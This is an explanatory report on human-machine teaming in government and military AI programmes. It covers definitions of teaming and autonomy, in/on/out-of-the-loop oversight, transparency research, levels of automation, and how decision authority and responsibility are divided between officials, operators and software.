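# Human-machine teaming in government AI programmes: what it requires and how human oversight is meant to work

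## What is human-machine teaming?

Human-machine teaming is a way of arranging work so that people and automated systems depend on each other to reach a shared goal, with each adjusting to the other. The term is most common in the armed forces, which use it for both headquarters planning software and drones that fly beside crewed aircraft. Civilian agencies have similar arrangements, in which officials and software handle the same benefit claims or visa applications, but they seldom call them teams. In both settings, governments usually state that a person keeps decision authority, meaning the right to decide what happens. This is different from the ability to carry out the decision and from responsibility for the result.

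One example of human-machine teaming is DASH 3 (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a US Air Force experiment held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked through simulated battle problems, such as planning an airstrike or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Software proposed several plans for each problem, and a person made the final choice. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute and that evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. People using traditional methods took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

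Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, qualified that comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and the participants worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The company with the best score had reformatted the briefing material so that its software could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's framework. The percentages also measure only the plans, not how well anyone chose among them.

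Choosing among solutions may be the harder part. The U.S. Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) reported that in an earlier round of the experiments, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. An officer reviewing all of one vendor's solutions in that hour would have had about 0.6 seconds for each. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron helped run the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". Humans keep that authority, but the work behind the decision has changed. *The Machine Staff*, a War on the Rocks commentary on the experiment, says the officer's job moves from building the analysis to questioning it.

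### Official definitions

Whether the officer in Las Vegas was part of a human-machine team depends on the definition. The broadest comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), also known as Joint Concept Note 1/18, a paper meant to guide thinking about future forces. Its lexicon has entries for "automated system" and "autonomous system" but none for teaming. In the main text, the ministry equates human-machine teams with the effective integration of people, AI and robotics into warfighting systems to outperform an opponent. This wording covers almost any combination that works well enough, and the machines range from an aircraft carrier refitted with AI to a disposable drone weighing under 200 grams.

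The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by an expert committee at the request of the Air Force Research Laboratory, borrows its basic definition from an earlier paper, under which at least one person and at least one AI system form a team if they must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task successfully. The committee adds the conditions researchers have long set for human teams, that members have distinct roles and depend on each other in pursuing a common goal. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but these are not team members. People who report separately to a superior and receive separate orders are not a team either. To qualify as a team member, an AI system must be capable of interdependence and have some autonomy in carrying out its part. The committee accepts that a person should be in charge, and it defends the word "teammate" against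 critics who would rather call the machine a tool.

This test depends mainly on interdependence, which is not a precise idea. *'Human-AI Teaming'*, a review of the committee's report, distinguishes two senses in which the committee uses the term. One concerns who takes responsibility for a function as circumstances change, and the other is an overlap in roles that lets members cover for each other. A system could be interdependent in one sense but not the other.

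In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a policy guide from the Royal United Services Institute in London and the Special Competitive Studies Project in Arlington, Virginia, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) distinguish "human-machine collaboration" from "human-machine teaming". They use the first term for cognitive tasks, above all decision-making, and the second for a wider range of complex tasks in physical space. Teaming requires a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. For example, when operators send a drone into contested airspace, their rules of engagement limit what the drone may do, and the targets it classifies on its own alter what they do next. The guide distinguishes this from artillery, because a gunner can largely predict what a gun will do and the gun generates no information the gunner must take into account. Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues expect the most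 advanced applications to combine collaboration and teaming.

The choice of definition affects what counts as teaming. The Air Force calls its planning experiment teaming, but Kaushal and colleagues would class the planning as collaboration because it is cognitive work. The British definition would count it as teaming if combining the officer and the software improved performance. The National Academies committee would count it only if the software took on a role and worked interdependently with the officer, which a count of valid plans cannot establish.

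Academic definitions can be even more demanding. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, includes continuing coordination and negotiation between people and software agents. The Air Force's usage is much less demanding. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (September 2026), Henley described teaming as having AI handle heavy data processing so that operators can decide faster and better. An ordinary decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person formally decides, would fit that division of labour. The word "teaming" in a programme's name is therefore weak evidence that the person and the machine adjust to each other.

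### Interaction, automation and autonomy

Human-machine interaction is the broadest of the related terms because it covers any exchange between a person and a machine. A clerk who looks up an address in a database interacts with it, but the database has no role of its own in the task. The National Academies committee calls teaming "a step beyond human-AI interaction".

Automation and autonomy, by contrast, describe what the machine can do. The National Academies committee defines automation as technology that performs tasks without continuous input from an operator, and autonomous systems as ones that can respond to situations their designers did not program or anticipate. The British lexicon distinguishes the two differently. It defines an automated system as one that follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system understands "higher-level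 intent and direction" and chooses its own course of action. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

These definitions matter when a government uses them to make promises. The UK Ministry of Defence stated in 2017 that it did not operate, and did not plan to develop, lethal autonomous weapons systems. It also accepted that Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, is "very highly automated". Under the ministry's wording, an autonomous machine must understand intent, which is a demanding test. A weapon could therefore engage targets by fixed rules, without a new human command, and still fall outside the promise.

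The ministry concedes that there is no agreed boundary for what counts as autonomous. In everyday military talk, people call a system autonomous if it lasts a long time, reacts to its surroundings and needs little oversight, a description that a landmine can meet. Nevada legislators had the same difficulty when they first wrote rules for driverless cars. They defined autonomous vehicles as those that substituted AI for human decision-making, which restricted sales of cars with crash avoidance and anti-lock brakes, and they quickly repealed the law.

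It is often more useful to ask how autonomous a person or machine is in a particular function than in general. The National Academies committee asks two questions, "autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what". A spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that purpose, however simple its programming. A soldier who may act only on an order has low autonomy for that action. Engineers have developed scales of automation to grade the levels in between.

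Human-machine teaming involves less than full autonomy, which Kaushal and colleagues define as people intervening only to design and start the system. A fully autonomous system lacks the interdependence that defines a team. Teams still need machines with some autonomy, especially when time is short, and Kaushal and colleagues expect teaming to be a step towards greater autonomy. A government's decision to adopt human-machine teaming therefore does not settle how much control people will keep.

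### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the person as being in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves or starts the action. The Reaper drone, for example, releases a weapon only when its remote crew commands it to. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a ship's crew sets Phalanx to detect and engage missiles automatically. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. Once soldiers have laid and armed a landmine, for example, it needs no further decision from anyone.

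Some documents use these phrases differently. The National Academies committee uses "on-the-loop" for control of systems that work too fast, or in too great a volume, for people to keep up. No one is expected to catch an error before it occurs, although a person may be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards. The committee uses "out-of-the-loop" for a human failing, the tendency of people who work with automation to notice and understand problems more slowly. A person can be out of the loop in this sense even when the system requires their approval.

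The loop itself also varies. A person may approve a single action, as with the drone crew, or supervise a process by reviewing work at intervals. In machine learning, the loop often means training, in which people label or correct the data a system learns from. Only approval guarantees that a person acts before the machine does. Correcting training data may improve a system's later behaviour, but it cannot stop an action already under way.

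US Army Cyber Command mixes these meanings. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that all work by its AI agents was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop". An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions through software tools with limited step-by-step direction. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that personnel watch the agents perform routine tasks, each machine team checks in with its human team daily, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) adds that people check the agents' work and retrain them when necessary. Both accounts describe supervision and correction, but neither establishes that someone approves each action before the agent takes it. Unless someone does, "on the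 loop" would be more exact.

Even a genuine approval step may leave the person little to decide. The UK Ministry of Defence warned in 2018 that AI might filter information until only one rational option remained, creating "the illusion of a human made decision".

### Where governments use it

In command and targeting, software turns intelligence into options for a commander. The Pentagon launched one such programme, Agent Network, in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and produce structured options within seconds, according to *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision" (MeriTalk, *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*). He made that promise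 at launch, when testing and operational evaluation were still to come.

Intelligence analysis comes a step earlier. Software sorts the images, signals and reports that surveillance produces and picks out what may matter, and analysts judge what it means. The usual reason for using software is that people alone could not work through the volume of data in time.

With uncrewed vehicles, the human and the machine share control of movement and sensors, and human attention limits how many machines one person can supervise. The British concept note describes trials in 2016 in which operators could manage four or five systems at once if none needed concentrated attention. They could keep watching four video feeds from circling drones, but flying one drone through complex terrain under threat takes all of a person's attention, so the other machines go unwatched. In other trials, one person could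 control 80 or more aircraft when the swarm appeared to the operator as a single entity. The number of machines a person can supervise therefore depends heavily on how designers present them.

In cyber defence, people and software work on the same networks, where attacks can unfold faster than a person can read the logs. Army Cyber Command gives each software agent a work role that humans also hold, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, but neither press account includes measurements to support this.

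Casework is the main civilian setting for human-machine teaming. In benefits, software may check a claim against other records and flag a possible overpayment, and an official then decides whether to investigate or change the award. Tax authorities score returns to choose which ones an examiner should review. In migration, software can sort applications by risk or complexity before a caseworker grants or refuses them. The software often acts before any formal decision is made, but it can determine who is scrutinised.

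### Why the vocabulary differs

Defence borrowed the language of teams from research on military crews. Psychologists have studied how these crews train and coordinate since the 1950s and 1960s, and by the mid-1990s researchers were discussing AI as a teammate for human operators. This research was available when the Air Force wanted to know how people would work with AI.

The armed forces also had a strategic reason to focus on human-machine teaming. Kaushal and colleagues argue that the United States and the United Kingdom can no longer assume a technological lead over a rival such as China, so any advantage must come from how well their forces combine people with machines. Cheap uncrewed systems also let a small force field many more platforms than it has people to operate them. Military planners are therefore interested in how well a crew and its equipment perform together against an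 enemy.

Civilian law starts from the person affected by a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and UK data protection law now has a test of whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in a decision. The EU's AI Act provides for "human oversight" of high-risk systems, including some used for public benefits and migration. Military rules also require human judgment, so the two traditions overlap. But someone who applies for a benefit or a visa is not part of the human-machine team. An office could process claims faster and with fewer errors on average while its staff barely looked at any single file. It would do well on team performance, but an applicant could still object that no person had really considered the case.

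## What must people and machines be able to do to work as a team?

The National Academies committee judged that a human-AI team will outperform either member working alone only if the person can understand and predict the AI system's behaviour, trust it to an appropriate degree, make accurate decisions using its output, and control it in time. The committee based this judgement on about 30 years of research, which found that people monitoring complex automation often misunderstood what it was doing and performed poorly when they had to step in.

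These four conditions all concern the person. In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) place demands on both the person and the machine. They start from how people coordinate, which they say has four requirements. The participants must agree to work together, be able to predict one another, be able to direct one another, and maintain "common ground", meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. The agreement, which they call a Basic Compact, usually goes unspoken. It commits each member to put the team's goals ahead of their own short-term goals, to correct misunderstandings, and to give notice before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital breaks the normal compact of the road, but can warn others by switching on the emergency lights.

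The ten challenges set out what this requires of a machine. It must take part in the compact, form an adequate model of its partners' aims, behave predictably and accept direction. It must make its status and intentions obvious and interpret its partners' signals. It must be able to negotiate goals and revise plans with its partners when circumstances change. It must also help direct the team's attention and limit the effort spent on coordinating. Klein and colleagues drew these demands from studies of human teams and from aviation, and they did not test which of the ten matter most.

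### A shared picture of the situation

A team can have all the right information on a screen and still lack common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he called that person to make sure, which was an aide's job. Radio operators deal with the same problem by saying "roger" to confirm that they have received a message.

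In a human-machine team, each side may lack information the other has. The software may have processed sensor data that no person has looked at, while the person may know the commander's intent or have read an intelligence report that the software never received. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that plans around three constraints when the operator knows that one of them no longer matters. If the agent shows its reasoning, the operator can tell it to ignore that constraint, but an operator who sees only the finished plan may never realise that a better one was available.

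### Predictability and timing

People plan their own actions around what they expect their teammates to do. Crews who have served together learn each other's habits, while organisations with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead. A machine's behaviour can be harder to learn. Klein and colleagues cite research on airline pilots who wondered what their flight management system was doing, why, and what it would do next.

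Human-machine teaming depends on each side adapting to the other, but making the machine more adaptable may not help. As a system adjusts more to an operator's working style, the operator can rely less on its behaviour and may become more reluctant to adapt in turn.

A machine can also hide a problem by compensating for it. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can correct for the uneven lift without alerting the crew. The crew may find out only when the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and they must then take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Designers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues write that such alarms tend to go off too early and too often, or too late.

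Every message also takes up someone's time. If benefits software alerted a caseworker to every trivial mismatch between two records, the caseworker would spend the day clearing alerts and might miss the one that mattered. A good teammate has to judge what the other person needs to know now, and software that can do this is much harder to build than software that just sends alerts.

### The means to redirect the machine

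Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, wrote that designers must ensure from the beginning that users can see what the automation is doing and will do next, and can redirect it fluently when they recognise a need to intervene. A stop button gives users only part of that ability to redirect, because stopping the machine hands all of its work back to the person.

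*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned these ideas into a design method with three tests. Observability means that team members can see the relevant parts of each other's status and knowledge. Predictability means that each member acts regularly enough for others to rely on when planning their own actions. Directability means that members can influence each other's behaviour, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning. The tests apply to the person as well as the machine. The aim is to have enough of each quality for the task, since too much information can do as much harm as too little.

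The method's inventors used it in a robotics competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The team first recorded a successful grasp and replayed it as a fixed script. The attempts kept failing because the robot could not check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then let the operator step through the script and see each movement in advance, but the operator still had to start again after any fault. The version that worked let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. Over five runs of the hose task, the operators used about 50 scripts, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the operators recovered each time.

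The team came first of the 26 that qualified, scoring 52 out of a possible 60 points, while the runner-up scored 39. DARPA had restricted communication with the robot to encourage autonomous designs, and the winners accepted a scoring penalty for communicating more. Their result shows that close human involvement can be competitive, but not how much it contributed to the win, because the teams also differed in skill and software quality.

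### A worked example

Johnson and colleagues' method starts with a table in which the designer breaks a job into steps, lists the abilities each step needs, and rates how well each team member could perform the step or support someone else performing it. The resulting dependencies are "hard" if the team cannot do the job without them, and "soft" if the performer could manage alone but would work faster or more reliably with help.

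Suppose an analyst and a computer-vision model have to find a particular white pickup truck in many hours of drone video. A simplified version of the table, with a column added for checking, might look like this.

| Step | Who performs it | Who supports, and how | Who checks, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the truck | Analyst | Model shows sample matches from old footage | Analyst rejects wrong matches before the search starts |
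| Choose the footage | Analyst | Model marks periods when cloud hides the road | Drone's sensor operator confirms where the camera was pointing |
| Scan the footage | Model | Analyst changes the search area as reports arrive | Analyst watches a random sample of footage that produced no alerts |
| Judge a possible match | Analyst | Model lists matching features and finds earlier sightings | Second analyst views the video without the model's label |
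| Follow the truck | Model | Analyst finds the truck again after it passes under trees | Analyst confirms at intervals that it is the same truck |
| Report the sighting | Analyst | Model fills in times and coordinates | Supervisor compares the report with the video |

Scanning is a hard dependency if there is more video than the analysts have time to watch. Judging a match is a soft one, because the analyst could do it unaided but would take longer to find the earlier sightings.

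For the scan, observability requires a map showing which footage the model has searched and how clear it was. Predictability requires the analyst to know when the model will raise an alert, for example whether it will flag a truck half hidden by a building. Directability requires a way to correct the truck's description during the search if a new report comes in that it has been repainted.

Dividing the work also creates new needs. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a blind person and a guide dog. The person needs help to navigate, and once the dog provides it, the person also needs a way to control where the dog goes. In the video search, an analyst who does all the watching knows which footage has not been watched. Once the model does the scanning, the analyst needs another way to find out what it missed. Checking the alerts will not reveal this, because a missed truck produces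 no alert, so the third row includes a random sample. The second analyst works without seeing the model's label to reduce automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence justifies.

A manual option that people seldom use may still be worth keeping. In the hose task, operators issued 99 percent of their arm commands through a convenient virtual arm and the other 1 percent by controlling individual joints. Johnson and colleagues say that three of the five runs would have failed without joint control. By the same reasoning, the analyst should still be able to search a stretch of road by eye when the model performs badly.

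### Transparency and calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. People who trust a system too much accept bad advice and those who trust it too little reject good advice, so people need some way to tell good advice from bad each time.

The situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, sorts the necessary information into three levels. The first is what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals and plans. The second is why, including the constraints it has considered. The third is what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and any uncertainty. In the video search, the agent might report that it is following a truck on the northern road, that it chose this truck because the colour and roof rack match, and that it will probably lose sight of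 the truck in the next town. Chen and colleagues later extended the model so that the person also gives the agent information about goals and reasoning.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested the three levels. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions. One block showed only basic information about the plans, one added the agent's reasoning, and one added both its reasoning and its projections and uncertainty. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so a participant who always followed its advice would have been wrong 37.5 percent of the time.

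Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, while workload and response time did not. According to Chen and colleagues, participants were also best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones when they had all three levels. This is stronger evidence of calibration than the rise in trust, since people can come to trust an unreliable system. Stowers and colleagues then repeated the study with a slightly different display that separated uncertainty from the other projections. Participants again performed best with the fullest display, but this time they took longer to respond. Both experiments used college students in a simulation, so the results may not carry over to trained crews.

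Adding information to a machine's explanation can make it less useful. Chen and colleagues describe another experiment, in which an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. When participants knew little about the new route, a short reason such as "dense fog ahead" improved their choices and made them less complacent. When the message also stated how old the information was, the improvement disappeared. The researchers thought participants might have found it hard to judge what an hour-old fog report, for example, meant for the route now. Yet participants reported more trust in the agent with this message than with the simpler one. A survey showing that staff trust a system is therefore poor evidence that they use it well.

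More recent experiments have had mixed results. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Higher transparency sped up decisions but did not make them more accurate. Letting participants choose how much to see did not improve accuracy either, and they asked for the fuller display on only 41 percent of missions. When the researchers combined these results with their earlier studies of the same task, higher transparency did improve accuracy. The combined result is stronger evidence than any one study, but it comes from a single research programme and a single simulated task.

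*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), which used a similar task, also found that transparency improved accuracy. In the same study, telling participants to slow down and check the display carefully whenever their trust was inappropriate had no effect on accuracy. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, information about the machine's confidence did not help either. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency usually helps but has sometimes made people too ready to agree with the machine. On this evidence, agencies have good reason to show users why a system recommends something and what it expects to happen. They still need to test the display with the people who will use it, because a detail that seems helpful can cancel the benefit.

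### Training together

People need practice with even a well-designed display. The National Academies committee recommends training the person and the AI system as a unit, so that the person learns what to expect from the system and when to doubt it. Besides receiving formal instruction, teams would rehearse in simulations that include disruptions and unusual cases, since a person who has only seen the system work well has little basis for recognising when it is working badly. The committee also suggests using briefings and after-action reviews to study the system's reasoning, because people have more time to absorb explanations then than during a mission.

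The committee found that much of the knowledge needed for this was missing. Researchers did not yet know what to train, when or how, and they lacked good measures of trust and methods for testing systems that change as they learn. The committee set out 57 research objectives, some of which it expected to take 10 to 15 years, and called them "fundamental prerequisites to the safe introduction of AI into critical operations". On that timetable, the last of the research would finish in the 2030s, but the Pentagon has already begun programmes such as Agent Network.

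RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study of the difficulties of pairing soldiers with AI, written for US Army Futures Command, compares the task to building a cohesive small unit. In the best units, soldiers can recognise each other in the dark by silhouette and gait, and the best staffs gradually learn their commander's style and needs. RAND expects the Army to learn lessons from civilian experience with AI but warns that it will have to adapt them substantially to military conditions.

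The comparison suggests that better displays would not be enough. This kind of familiarity comes from long experience with the same partner, but software can change overnight. After an update, a model might handle poor light better and partly hidden vehicles worse, and its operators would have to relearn when to rely on it. An agency that trains its staff only when it first installs a system could not be sure that their habits still suit the current version.

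### Teammate or tool?

Some researchers reject the idea of machine teammates. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that teams rely on, so people would find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate people when they should be building powerful tools under human control. It can also obscure people's responsibility for what a machine does.

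Klein and colleagues conceded in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of compact people make with each other. At best, they thought, future agents might be teammates in the way a young child or a novice can be, with a literal understanding of language and little ability to anticipate. Current language models handle ordinary language far better than the systems of 2004. But fluent conversation is not one of the ten demands, and it does not guarantee that a system will warn its user before it reaches its limits.

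The main reply is that "team" describes a relationship in the work and doesn't imply that the machine is a person. Johnson and colleagues explain interdependence with a locomotive and a cargo wagon. The wagon cannot move without the locomotive, and the locomotive cannot deliver the cargo without the wagon, though neither has intentions. The National Academies committee defends the word because it makes designers consider communication and coordination as well as the machine's own task. The committee also wants a person in charge, so a teammate in its sense need not be an equal.

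This reply works for designers, who can list the dependencies and build support for each one, but it is weaker for users, who see only the word "teammate". A caseworker or a soldier may reasonably expect a teammate to notice when something is wrong and speak up, as a colleague would. If the system only answers when asked, "tool" gives them a more accurate idea of how closely they need to watch it.

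## How is decision authority divided between people and machines?

An agency that installs a system has to settle which decisions the machine may make, whether staff think of it as a teammate or a tool. Engineers have worked on this question since the 1950s. They first compared what people and machines do well, then graded how much a machine does without a person, and later graded each stage of a decision separately.

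### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control for a committee of the US National Research Council. In one chapter, Fitts and his co-authors compared people with the machines of the day. They judged people better at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at five: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

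Taken literally, Fitts's list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. Some of its entries are now out of date, because software routinely recalls facts from vast stores and finds patterns in images. His group had warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do.

De Winter and Dodou (2011) document in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that the Fitts list is still in use. In a concept note of May 2024, the UK Government divided military decision-making in much the same way, assigning improvisation, judgment and inductive reasoning to people, and speed, repetition and deduction to machines. It credited the comparison to Hoffman and colleagues, whom de Winter and Dodou count among the list's critics.

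Critics point out that the list ignores fatigue, job satisfaction and the organisation around the operator, as well as tasks that people and machines can do equally well or that neither can do. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the whole approach because, in their view, giving a task to a computer changes what the person is good and bad at, rather than simply replacing a human weakness with a machine strength. For example, an official who no longer compares records by hand may become worse at spotting a false match.

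De Winter and Dodou reply that a theory need not include every variable, and that the list captures the main regularity in automation, which is that organisations automate what machines do better. But they defend the list as an explanation of past design choices, and an agency deciding what to automate next needs guidance. Comparing abilities also does not settle who should have authority, because even if software predicts overpayments more accurately than an official, it does not follow that it should be allowed to cut a payment.

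### Ten levels of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people and computers could share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Operators on the surface had to cope with murky water and delayed signals, and nobody could yet build a robot able to do the whole job alone. The practical option was to give the computer part of the work, so Sheridan and Verplank needed to describe the arrangements between full human control and full automation.

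Their scale has ten levels. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, the computer does the following:

1. It gives no help, so the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead.
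7. It acts and then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The human is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. The scale therefore covers both authority and information. A person who learns of every action may be able to reverse a bad one, but at level 9 they may never find out that it happened.

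Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical on a screen, because in both the computer recommends an action and the person can refuse it. If the person does nothing, a level 5 system takes no action, while a level 6 system goes ahead once the time allowed for a veto has passed.

### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose an air-defence system gives its operator ten seconds to veto each launch. With one incoming missile, the operator has the full ten seconds. With five engagements at once, all sharing the same ten-second window, the operator has two seconds for each. The figures are invented, but the calculation is general:

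time per decision = length of the window × number of operators ÷ number of simultaneous decisions

If a proper check takes four seconds, the operator can complete only two, and under a veto the other three interceptors launch unchecked. At level 5, which requires the operator's approval, those three would stay on the ground, and the missiles they were meant to stop might get through. A second operator would raise the average time available to four seconds, just enough for a check, but a raid of ten missiles would bring it back to two.

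The same calculation applies to office work. If 1,000 benefit reductions take effect on Friday unless an official stops them, and the official has 35 working hours to review them, that leaves an average of 2.1 minutes per household. This assumes the official does nothing else and loses no time between files.

Boardman and McNeish, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, accept in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that live supervision will sometimes be impossible. Their examples are close-range defences that must respond too fast for a person to supervise, and groups of systems too numerous for their supervisors. People may then have only the controls they set in advance, such as limits on where and when a system operates and what it may do, and rules for when it must abort.

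In the missile example, the important human decision may therefore come before the raid, when a commander chooses whether to switch on automatic firing, in which sector and against what kinds of target. The commander has more time than the operator but less information, because the missiles have not yet appeared. Boardman and McNeish note that this kind of control has to account for possible legal and moral problems in advance.

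### Four stages of a decision

A single level also gives little information about how the recommendation was produced. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system can be almost fully automatic in one and manual in another. They advised designers to set each level first by its effect on users, including their workload and understanding of the situation, and then to consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

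The table applies the four stages to simplified versions of two government systems.

| Stage | Software that flags benefit claims | Air-defence battery |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software collects pay, bank and address records overnight, with no person involved | Radar searches the sky and starts a track for each object, with no person involved |
| Analysing it | Software compares the records with each claim and scores the chance of an overpayment | Software classifies each track as a missile, a hostile aircraft or a friendly one |
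| Choosing | Software sends claims above a cut-off score to an official, with a proposed reduction (level 4) | Software ranks the threats and recommends an interceptor and a firing time (level 4) |
| Acting | Software changes the payment once the official approves (level 5) | Battery launches once the operator approves (level 5) |

Both agencies could truthfully say that no payment changes and no missile launches without a person's approval. But by the time that person decides, the machine has already done most of the analysis behind the decision. The official sees a claim with a high score and a proposed reduction, and the operator sees a symbol marked as a missile. Each can refuse, but neither has an independent reason to do so unless the system gives them access to the evidence behind the score or label. Misclassified tracks contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003.

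The official's authority also covers only the cases that reach them. Suppose the software scores 100,000 claims and the official decides the 2,000 that exceed the cut-off. Nobody reviews the other 98,000, even if some contain large errors. If a manager lowers the cut-off so that the software flags 5,000 claims, another 3,000 households come under scrutiny before any official has considered their cases. The manager's choice of cut-off may therefore affect more people than anything the official does, although it is not recorded on any individual file.

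The air-defence battery requires equivalent choices. People decide what combination of speed, height and route the software will treat as a missile, and what level of certainty to require. In both systems, people exercise authority over the early stages by setting rules for every case, months before the official or the operator sees one.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, distinguish ability, authority, control and responsibility, which a phrase such as "the human decides" conflates. Ability is having the means and skill to do something, authority is being allowed to do it, and control is steering what happens. Responsibility is the duty to see that it goes well and to answer for it if it does not. Flemisch and colleagues want these to be consistent, so that nobody has authority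 they lack the ability to use, or responsibility for something they had neither the ability nor the authority to influence.

The operator facing five missiles fails this test. The operator is authorised to veto all five launches but can check only two, so the software controls the other three. If one of those three interceptors hits an airliner, an inquiry may find that the operator could have stopped it. That would be true of any one launch considered alone, even though the operator could not check all five.

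In the benefits example, ability, authority, control and responsibility can fall to four different parties. The supplier may be the only one able to explain a score. A manager has authority over the cut-off, and the software controls which claims reach the official. The official, whose name is on the decision, takes responsibility for it. If a benefit is wrongly reduced, the official may be the easiest person to blame despite having had the least influence over the decision. An agency could correct this by giving the official more time and evidence, or by making the manager answer for the effects of the cut-off. Only reminding officials to be careful would not correct it.

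Consistency requires an agency to give anyone it grants authority the ability to use it, but the agency need not grant authority to whoever has the most ability. A machine might detect fraud better than any official, and a government could still reserve the decision for a person because the claimant is entitled to a human decision. Law and policy impose several limits of this kind.

Flemisch and colleagues developed these distinctions partly for highly automated cars, where the driver and the vehicle can each take over from the other. Such cars need a further kind of authority, the authority to change who has authority.

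### When authority shifts during a task

A fixed division of work between people and machines may suit a quiet watch but fail during an attack. De Winter and Dodou quote the engineer William Rouse, who asked in 1994 why designers should permanently assign a task to a person or a computer when either could do it acceptably. In an adaptive scheme, authority over a task moves between the person and the computer during the work.

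An experimental underwater arm at MIT in the late 1970s divided control between operator and computer in a simple way. The operator could teach it to unscrew a nut by recording a series of positions for the computer to repeat. The computer kept turning and pulling until the force on the arm showed that the nut was free, then handed control back. The operator could take over at any point by moving the control stick. Sheridan's group called this "trading control", because one side gives the task up to the other, and used "sharing control" for when the person and the computer worked on a task together.

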